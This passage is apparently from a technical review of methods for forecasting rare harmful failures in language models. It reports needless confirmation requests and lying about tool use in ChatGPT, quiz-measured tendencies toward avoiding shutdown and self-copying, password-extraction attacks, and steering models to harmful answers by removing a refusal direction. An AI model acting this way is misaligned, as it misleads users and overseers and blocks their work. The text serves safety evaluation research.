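| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

An ordinary test of 1,000 queries, with one answer each, would find no failures 99.9% of the time, but the developer should expect a failure in the first million uses. More than 90% of the expected failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of queries. The behaviour frequency, here the share of queries with an elicitation probability above 10%, would be about one in 2.6 million.

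The forecast is much more precise than the rule of three. After 1,000 clean queries, that rule gives an upper limit of 3,000 failures in a million uses, while the forecast is 1.3. This added precision depends on assuming that the line continues. Without that assumption, up to 0.3% of queries could be of an unseen kind that always causes a failure, and the limit would still be 3,000.

The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the test. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast risk for the worst of a million queries would be 1.3% rather than 6.5%. If it had a probability of 10^−3.5, the forecast would be 20%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

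#### Why the scores might follow a line

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel form by analogy with training. A model's average error on new text falls predictably, following a power law, as developers use more computing power for training. Searching through more queries for the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might improve predictably too. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that the line will continue beyond the test data.

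Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the Gumbel form alone isn't enough. The forecast needs a tail that is close to exponential, which is a stronger condition. For example, the highest value in a large sample from a normal distribution also approaches a Gumbel form, but the logarithm of that distribution's tail keeps bending downwards instead of becoming straight, as it would for an exponential tail. Whether a given model meets the condition on a given set of queries is an empirical question.

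### Accuracy on harmful instructions

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 kinds of harmful instructions. For each kind, a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not harmless wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw the instructions out. The researchers measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They split the queries into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the measured result.

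They also tried a simpler method, a log-normal fit, which uses all the test scores instead of the top ten and assumes they follow a bell curve. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Average error | Straight-line forecast | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

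The straight-line forecast did better on all three measures, especially on behaviour frequency. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a forecast that might decide a release. Jones and colleagues report that the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The absolute errors were small, below two percentage points, because the probability of any one exact sentence is usually tiny.

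Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7, but barely improved the log-normal fit. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Someone who knew Q exactly would forecast the level that one in n queries exceeds. That forecast would still be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the level. At 34%, the straight-line forecasts are therefore too high on the whole, which is the safer direction.

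#### Counting any useful answer

The probability that a model produces one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability that it gives any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 when failures were rare, and counted those that contained the keyword. The highest scores often fell along a straight line, but not for every kind of instruction.

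The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict risk in deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries. Their average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

These are the paper's best results for a realistic measure of harm, but they require a lot of sampling. At 100 answers per query, a test of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 answers, ten times as many as a deployment of 10,000 queries, each asked once. Even so, 100 answers per query are too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the sampling by dropping queries that look unlikely to reach the top ten, or by using importance sampling, which makes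 rare answers more common in the test and then corrects for the change.

### Power-seeking and red-teaming

The method can also be used when there is no attacker. In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether a developer's instructions could make a model choose undesirable actions. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model what role to play) for fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, it had to say whether it would rather create new policies for a government agency or analyse data about existing ones. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the undesirable option.

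The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the undesirable option the more likely one, with average errors of 14 and 18 points. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

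The straight-line forecast of behaviour frequency was off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the log-normal fit was off by more than 10,000. These results show that the method can work on ordinary instructions as well as attacks. They provide less evidence about power-seeking itself, because a model that picks an option in a quiz may act differently when it has real work to do.

The forecasts could also help with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Suppose a tester can pay for 50,000 attack queries from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one. Jones and colleagues used small samples from both to forecast which option would produce the single most effective attack. Across 223 such choices, the forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option was more than 100 times as effective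 as the other, the forecast was right 79% of the time. A forecast used this way only has to rank the options correctly, and a mistake wastes some computing time.

### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

In the red-teaming experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that the method is inherently biased upward. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a line through the top ten scores overshoots on average for almost any test and deployment size a developer would choose.

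Part of the reason is that the method treats the highest of m scores as the level that one query in m exceeds. On average, the highest score lies above that level, while the tenth-highest lies almost exactly where the method places it. The fitted line therefore rises too fast, and the error grows the further the line is extended. If the tail isn't straight, that adds a second error. When very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, the forecast overshoots further, and when they are more common, the two errors partly cancel.

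Forecasts can be far too low when the deployment contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test missed. Suppose one query in 650 is of this kind. A test of 96 queries has an 86% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 1,920 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and their trend provides no information about the dangerous ones. A developer would need a larger test or some other way to find the dangerous queries, because measuring the ordinary ones more precisely would not help.

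Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that each of eleven open models would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, each model's forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the typical forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

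Forty-four prompts is a very small test, but forecasts from larger tests have also been wrong, and in both directions. In a separate analysis of one small model, deployments were ten times as large as the tests. Forecasts for a similar measure were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. The safe bias that Jones and colleagues observed may therefore not hold for other queries or other kinds of harm.

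### Training a model to fail predictably

A developer can try to change the model to make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. At each step, they split a pool of tasks into a small test and a large deployment, used the test to forecast the deployment's worst results, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

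At first, models often became more predictable by getting worse, because a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if the model fails more often. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise the risk on a task.

In the first of two experiments, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attacks, but about one in 300 had an ending that a search program had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts would usually contain none of these, while the 891 deployment prompts nearly always included some. Training reduced the forecast's average squared error from 3.08 to 0.07 on passwords that the model had not seen, so a typical forecast went from being wrong by almost two orders of magnitude to being wrong by about a quarter of one. In a version with stricter instructions and larger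 models, training the model directly against leaks left an average squared error of 0.56 with 4 billion parameters and 7.71 with 8 billion, compared with 0.11 and 0.97 for training on the forecast error.

In the original game, both kinds of training also reduced the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which leaves a developer with little need for a forecast. The better argument for training on the forecast error is that it damaged the model less. Models trained this way answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while models trained directly against leaks answered only 0 to 9 normally.

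The second experiment used a program that moves through a small grid and tries to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 650 was full of them. Training on the forecast error reduced the squared error by a factor of about 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the program directly to do well on the same grids. After a further statistical correction to both forecasts, training on the forecast error did better, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for direct training.

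Schwarzer and Niekum report that the original training method greatly improved the forecast on real, toxic prompts from WildChat, but the models had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. They do not count these runs as evidence for the method. A version that penalises large changes to the model left 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

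The training pools in both main experiments included the rare dangerous tasks, which is an important limitation. The model learned from optimised attacks on some passwords and then faced similar attacks on others. A developer can train on known examples of a rare failure, but this does not help with a failure that nobody has found. The method also needs independent checks, because a model trained to make one forecast accurate may remain unpredictable in ways that the forecast does not measure.

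### How far the forecasts reach

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, but a forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would cover six. They argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation, since each tenfold increase is the same short distance on a logarithmic plot. That is true only if the line stays straight, and the WildChat results suggest that a real tail can change shape along the way. Nobody can check the far end of such a forecast before release, but a developer could check it in stages by comparing a forecast for the first 100,000 uses with what happens and then fitting the line again.

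All the forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that the test and the deployment draw queries from the same source. They checked them against more queries from the same generator, not against real traffic. Attackers adapt to the model they face, so their later queries may be more effective than earlier ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a case where the test contained only the mildest kind of password attack and the deployment contained the others. Training still reduced the error by a similar factor, but the remaining error was about six times as large. The training had used the same mismatch, so this did not test an unexpected change.

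The Claude models in the original study date from 2024 and answered without a long reasoning stage. Many current models reason first, and the probability of a harmful answer depends on that reasoning, so a single pass over a chosen answer no longer gives its overall probability. The tester also has to sample many pieces of reasoning, and the method loses much of its speed.

#### Episodes with many steps

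Jones and colleagues forecast single responses. The grid experiment extends this modestly, to episodes of up to ten moves, each scored as a whole. The main version computed each score exactly, which is possible in a tiny grid but not for an agent working on a real computer, so Schwarzer and Niekum also estimated the scores from sampled episodes during training. With 16 episodes per grid, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 30, and the program got better at its task. With one episode per grid, the forecast still improved, but the program's average score on ordinary grids fell from 0.76 to 0.16.

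For a language-model agent, the elicitation probability would be the chance that an episode starting from a given task contains the failure. If this chance is about 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest tasks, seeing ten failures on one such task would take about 10,000 episodes, and testing 1,000 tasks this way would take 10 million. That is more than the 3 million failure-free episodes needed to directly put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate.

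Testers could use less compute by taking records of real episodes, stopping each one just before a dangerous decision, and measuring the probability that the next action is harmful. This could work for a specific action, such as deleting a database, if the tester knows where to stop and has enough varied records from late in long episodes. It would miss failures that build up over many harmless-looking steps. Extrapolating from the worst test results also forecasts what happens with more episodes of the same length, not longer ones.

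## Sampling methods for estimating very small failure probabilities

Forecasting from the worst test results requires knowing how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer. When harmful answers are rare, estimating that probability takes a great many graded samples. Researchers have developed methods that need fewer samples, but some can give an estimate that looks precise and is wrong by a factor of 50 or more.

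### The cost of plain sampling

If a tester samples n answers and the failure rate p is small, the number of failures averages np and typically varies by about √(np) from one test to the next. The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

1/√(np).

To estimate a failure rate with an error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures. That takes 100,000 answers if the rate is one in 1,000, and 100 million if it is one in a million. An upper bound of one in a million takes only 3 million failure-free answers, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is just below the bound or a thousand times lower.

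A developer needs to know the failure rate to tell whether a fix has made a rare failure rarer, or to compare two very reliable models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models with 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. Both look near-perfect on a benchmark, but the first fails a hundred times as often. They conclude that plain sampling takes too many model runs to estimate such rates precisely.

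### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Write P(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) for the probability that the altered version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. After sampling n answers from the altered version, the tester estimates the original failure rate as

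(1/n) × the sum of h(x) P(x)/Q(x) over all n answers.

An answer's weight is P(x)/Q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. A failure that the altered version produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method suits language models because both probabilities can be calculated exactly from the token probabilities. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the original can.

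Suppose a model fails once in a million answers and an altered version fails 20% of the time. If the alteration makes every failing answer 200,000 times as likely, 400 samples from the altered version are enough to estimate the original model's failure rate with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million. Real alterations increase the probability of some failures much more than others, so the weights differ and a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate.

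### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and breaks the rare event into a chain of likelier stages:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K,

where p_k is the chance of reaching stage k from the stage before. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps those that reach the first stage, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues from there.

With six stages of probability 0.1, the whole event has a probability of one in a million. If each stage has N runs and a success probability s, the relative error under ideal conditions is about

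√(K(1 − s)/(sN)),

which is 23% for six stages of 1,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million complete runs to do as well. The ideal conditions are that the copies behave independently and that all runs at a given stage have the same chance of going on to fail. In practice, copies share a history and tend to end alike, so the error is larger. The tester also needs a score that shows which unfinished runs have got furthest towards failure.

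### Predicting a single rare token

The study of low-probability estimation in language models began with Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory. Wu and Hilton asked how often random text would make a small model predict a particular next token. The model always chose its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the input.

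The experiments used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. Each kind of text had 256 target tokens, chosen to have true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had enough computing for about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million token as zero 94% of the time.

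Two of their methods used importance sampling to favour inputs that pushed the model towards the target token. Two others tried to estimate the probability from the network's internal activations, without finding any input that produced the token. The better of these split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined parts from different inputs, so that n recordings gave n² artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

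ARC is still more interested in estimates from the network's internals, because finding an input that causes a failure may be impossible in practice. Its example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could present a similar problem. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that methods that don't rely on finding bad inputs could detect more kinds of catastrophic behaviour.

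The 2024 experiments are far from that goal. ARC acknowledges that a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and that the behaviours that matter probably involve long outputs and interaction with the world.

#### Splitting inside the network

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the same benchmark. The method starts with a population of internal activations and raises the required score for the target token in stages. At each stage, it discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and changes the copies slightly, trying to keep them typical of the input text.

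The splitting estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities than those from Wu and Hilton's best internal method, which were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were also more scattered, so the better method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

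Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had avoided this problem by adjusting all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not know those probabilities. Splitting assumes a particular statistical distribution for the activations to keep them typical, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution fitted badly.

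Even the values used as true probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens. They are estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text, so a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times and its estimate has a relative error of nearly 50%.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Most developers worry more about harmful answers than about single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) fixed the prompt and asked how often random sampling would produce a harmful answer. They gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT prompts without jailbreaks.

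An AI grader judged Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer harmful for 1.6% of the prompts. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each prompt, the grader found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the prompts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Some of this increase could come from grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of prompts, even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders make mistakes, and these mistakes matter more as the failure becomes rarer.

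To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, they altered each model by partly removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests. They could also mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write the first few tokens and the original finish. An automatic search on 10% of the prompts chose the settings.

The estimates from 1,000 altered samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rarest.

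These comparisons provide little evidence about probabilities much below one in 10,000. At that rate, the 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average, and the comparisons left out prompts whose samples contained no failures. The method can return estimates as small as 5 in a trillion, but nobody has checked an estimate that small by counting failures.

The weights can also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly counts one ordinary refusal as a failure among 1,000 samples from the altered model, that refusal will probably have a weight above 1, because the altered model refuses less often than the original. The mistake would then add more than 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

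#### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the prompts in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one prompt about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when a user words the same request differently.

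The researchers used 30% of the rewritten prompts to predict the worst probabilities among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This improves on forecasts that use the probability of one fixed sentence. But they split the prompts at random, so rewrites of the same question appeared in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the response to new questions.

### Splitting unfinished answers

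Altering a model requires some idea of what makes it fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses splitting on answers from the original model. The program pauses a set of unfinished answers at regular points, groups similar ones and gives each group about the same number of continuations.

For example, if five of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, the program might copy them until there are 500 and give each copy a hundredth of the original weight. It would also reduce the other 995 to 500 and raise their weights to compensate. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is right on average, no matter how badly the program groups the answers.

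A bad grouping still wastes samples. In one experiment, a small model trained on children's stories continued a story opening. The failure was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the continuation and a toxicity score later, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to tell from the first few words how a story will end. Random grouping was only 0.18 times as efficient.

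Even with a twofold gain, the best version of splitting would need nearly 4 million answers to estimate this probability to within 10%, compared with about 8 million for plain sampling. With the 14,336 samples used in each run, the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 runs was within 1% to 4% of the true value for their best versions, but their reference sample of about a million answers contained only about 13 failures. The reference estimate therefore has an error of about 28%, which is too large to confirm agreement within 1% to 4%.

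They also tested harmful prompts on larger models, where the failures were much more common. In two categories for Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, plain sampling should have done about as well as their method with the same number of answers. In a third category, with a rate of 0.25%, the spread of their method's estimates between runs was about 27% of the true rate, compared with an expected 62% for plain sampling.

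*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses another method from physics. A program cuts a finished answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new answer in a way that makes extreme answers more common. It then combines runs with different degrees of this bias to recover the original probabilities.

They applied this to an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories and looked for text that was very hard to read. With about as many tokens as plain sampling, the method found texts that were orders of magnitude rarer. The most extreme texts failed in an unexpected way, repeating syllables such as "ru" dozens of times, even though the model assigned them quite high probability. In the rarest part of the range, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly 100%, so estimates there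 are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The method works without access to the model's weights but needs a score that rises smoothly as an answer approaches failure.

### Reversing the effect of safety training

Developers often train a model further to make a known failure rarer, and they keep copies from before and after. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between the two copies to make the failure common again. If B(u) is the probability of the next token u before the training and F(u) is its probability afterwards, the amplified model uses probabilities in proportion to

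B(u) × [B(u)/F(u)]^α.

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 move the model further from its training.

In the main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret strings safely. The model failed when it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from each copy of the model typically contained no failures, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Plain sampling required several hundred thousand to show that it had. At α = 4.5, the amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 samples.

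To get back to the original rate, the method relies on the logarithm of the failure rate rising in a roughly straight line as α increases. It first scans many values of α without grading the answers, measures how much the model's behaviour changes, and chooses a point where the line still appears straight. It then grades one batch of samples at that point, α*, and extrapolates:

P(α) = P(α*) × e^(s(α − α*)).

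To estimate the slope s, the program calculates how quickly the probability of each failure in the batch changes with α, then averages these values. An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead fits a line to graded samples at several points. They report that it needed 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling on Qwen 3 4B.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts in 41 cases, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. For short pieces of code, each test needed about 1,000 graded samples and 2,600 ungraded ones, while counting failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of samples at the lowest rates. Fixed programs graded the samples, which avoids the false alarms of an AI grader.

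The method works only for failures that the training made rarer or more common, so it may reveal nothing about a failure that nobody thought to train against. All the evidence for it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

### Failures that altered sampling misses

The usual error calculation for importance sampling uses only the failures in the sample, so it cannot account for a kind of failure that the sample missed. In an invented example, a model fails in a familiar way once in 10 million answers and in an unfamiliar way nine times in 10 million. An altered version fails in the familiar way in 20% of answers and in the unfamiliar way once in 100,000 answers.

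A test of 1,000 altered samples would then contain about 200 familiar failures. In 99% of such tests, there would be no unfamiliar failures, and the estimate would be one in 10 million with an apparent error of 6%, although the true rate is ten times higher. In the other 1%, a single unfamiliar failure with a very large weight would push the estimate to about 90 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every individual estimate would be wrong.

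Reichherzer and colleagues found real cases like this when the model wrote whole functions, which can fail in several ways. They measured coverage, the share of failures in a large plain sample whose program also appeared among the amplified model's failures. The table gives measured results for five of their twelve cases. Each estimate is divided by the directly counted rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1.

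| Counted failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling, same batch | Importance sampling, batch chosen with graded trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.70 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low. Its 95% interval ran from 0.8% to 2% of the counted rate, so the estimate looked quite precise. In the second row, one heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation did better in both cases because it does not require the amplified model to produce the same failing programs. But it assumes the line stays straight, and in the fourth row its estimate was five times too high even though coverage was good.

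A tester cannot check coverage without a large plain sample, which these methods are meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates from the same batch. A large gap between the estimates is a useful warning, but both can be wrong even when they are close. In the third row, they differ by a factor of only three, and both are far too low.

Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Two methods had altered the sampling to find the original kind of failure, and their estimates for the broadest definition were about 60% too low. Most versions of splitting gave estimates within about 2%, because they sample from the original model. But splitting can also miss failures if its score rates their early stages as harmless. With random grouping, 91% of runs returned an estimate of zero.

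Drawing some of the samples from the original model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a tester takes 100 of 1,000 samples from the original model, no sample can have a weight above 10, which prevents the largest overestimates. But if the altered version never produces a certain kind of failure, those 100 samples are the only evidence about it. If none of them shows it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate.

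### Long agent episodes

None of these experiments involved an agent working for hours. The answers in Dorman and colleagues' experiments were about 100 tokens long, and Reichherzer and colleagues studied short functions. Angell and colleagues leave reasoning models and longer conversations to future work, but they do give a formula for them. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps:

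[P(x₁)/Q(x₁)] × [P(x₂)/Q(x₂)] × … × [P(x_T)/Q(x_T)].

This product varies greatly between long episodes. As a rough illustration, suppose the logarithm of each step's weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the effective sample size is 37% of the number of episodes. After 1,000 steps, it is 0.005%, so 100,000 episodes would give about as much information as five. A tester could reduce the problem by altering the agent only at a few dangerous steps, but would have to know which steps those are. For a reasoning model, the weight must also cover the reasoning, which makes each step longer.

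Splitting seems more suitable, since many episodes already pass through recognisable stages. An agent that destroys a company's database might first find an administrator's password, then connect to the live system, then prepare the command. If a one-in-a-million failure had six stages spread evenly over a 24-hour episode, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before, 1,000 runs per stage would take as much computing as 1,000 full episodes. By the ideal formula, this would estimate the failure rate to within about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million full episodes for the same accuracy.

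To do this, the tester would have to save and restore an agent's complete state at each stage, including running programs and anything the agent has changed in other systems. The tester could do this in a simulated company, but not after the agent has emailed a real customer. The test would still take at least 24 hours.

The score of progress is probably the hardest part of splitting. A tester can write down the stages of a known failure, but an agent that destroys the data by an unexpected route would appear to be making no progress. Some failures, such as a single harmful command in an otherwise normal episode, have no visible stages at all. Splitting can't help with these because nothing shows that a run is getting closer to failure before the failure happens.

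## Predicted failure rates checked against real use

Extrapolation and importance sampling estimate how often a model fails on a chosen set of inputs. To find out whether it fails as often in real use, a developer has to write down a forecast, release the model and count the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, as described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

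### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, uses people's conversations with one model to estimate how the next model will behave. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
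3. Run an automated audit on the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

OpenAI's usual safety tests, called Challenging Prompts, use real messages that made earlier models misbehave. They can show which of two models handles hard cases better, but a 10% failure rate on these prompts does not directly predict the rate in ordinary use. Deployment simulation uses a random sample of messages, so its failure rate can serve directly as a forecast.

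The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

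The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply only to ordinary chat.

### When the forecasts were made

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

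After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Correcting the mistakes made deployment simulation look worse in both comparisons, and they report the results before and after the corrections.

### Accuracy of the forecasts

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, 60 forecasts in all. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

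The correlation is weaker evidence for the forecasts than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others and their order changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

The table shows six of the 20 measured results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

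| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common. Chance cannot explain this error. If the replay used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it contained about three cases, whereas the actual rate would have produced about 70.

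Before looking at the results, the researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that nothing changes from GPT-5.2. They scored a forecast p, after K cases in N responses, as

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N.

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, because much worse scores on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the gain on lying about tools. Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average, so it is a poor measure of how well the method forecasts rare ones.

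The simulation was more useful when a rate changed a lot. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot, so they can't tell when to trust the simulation over the old rate.

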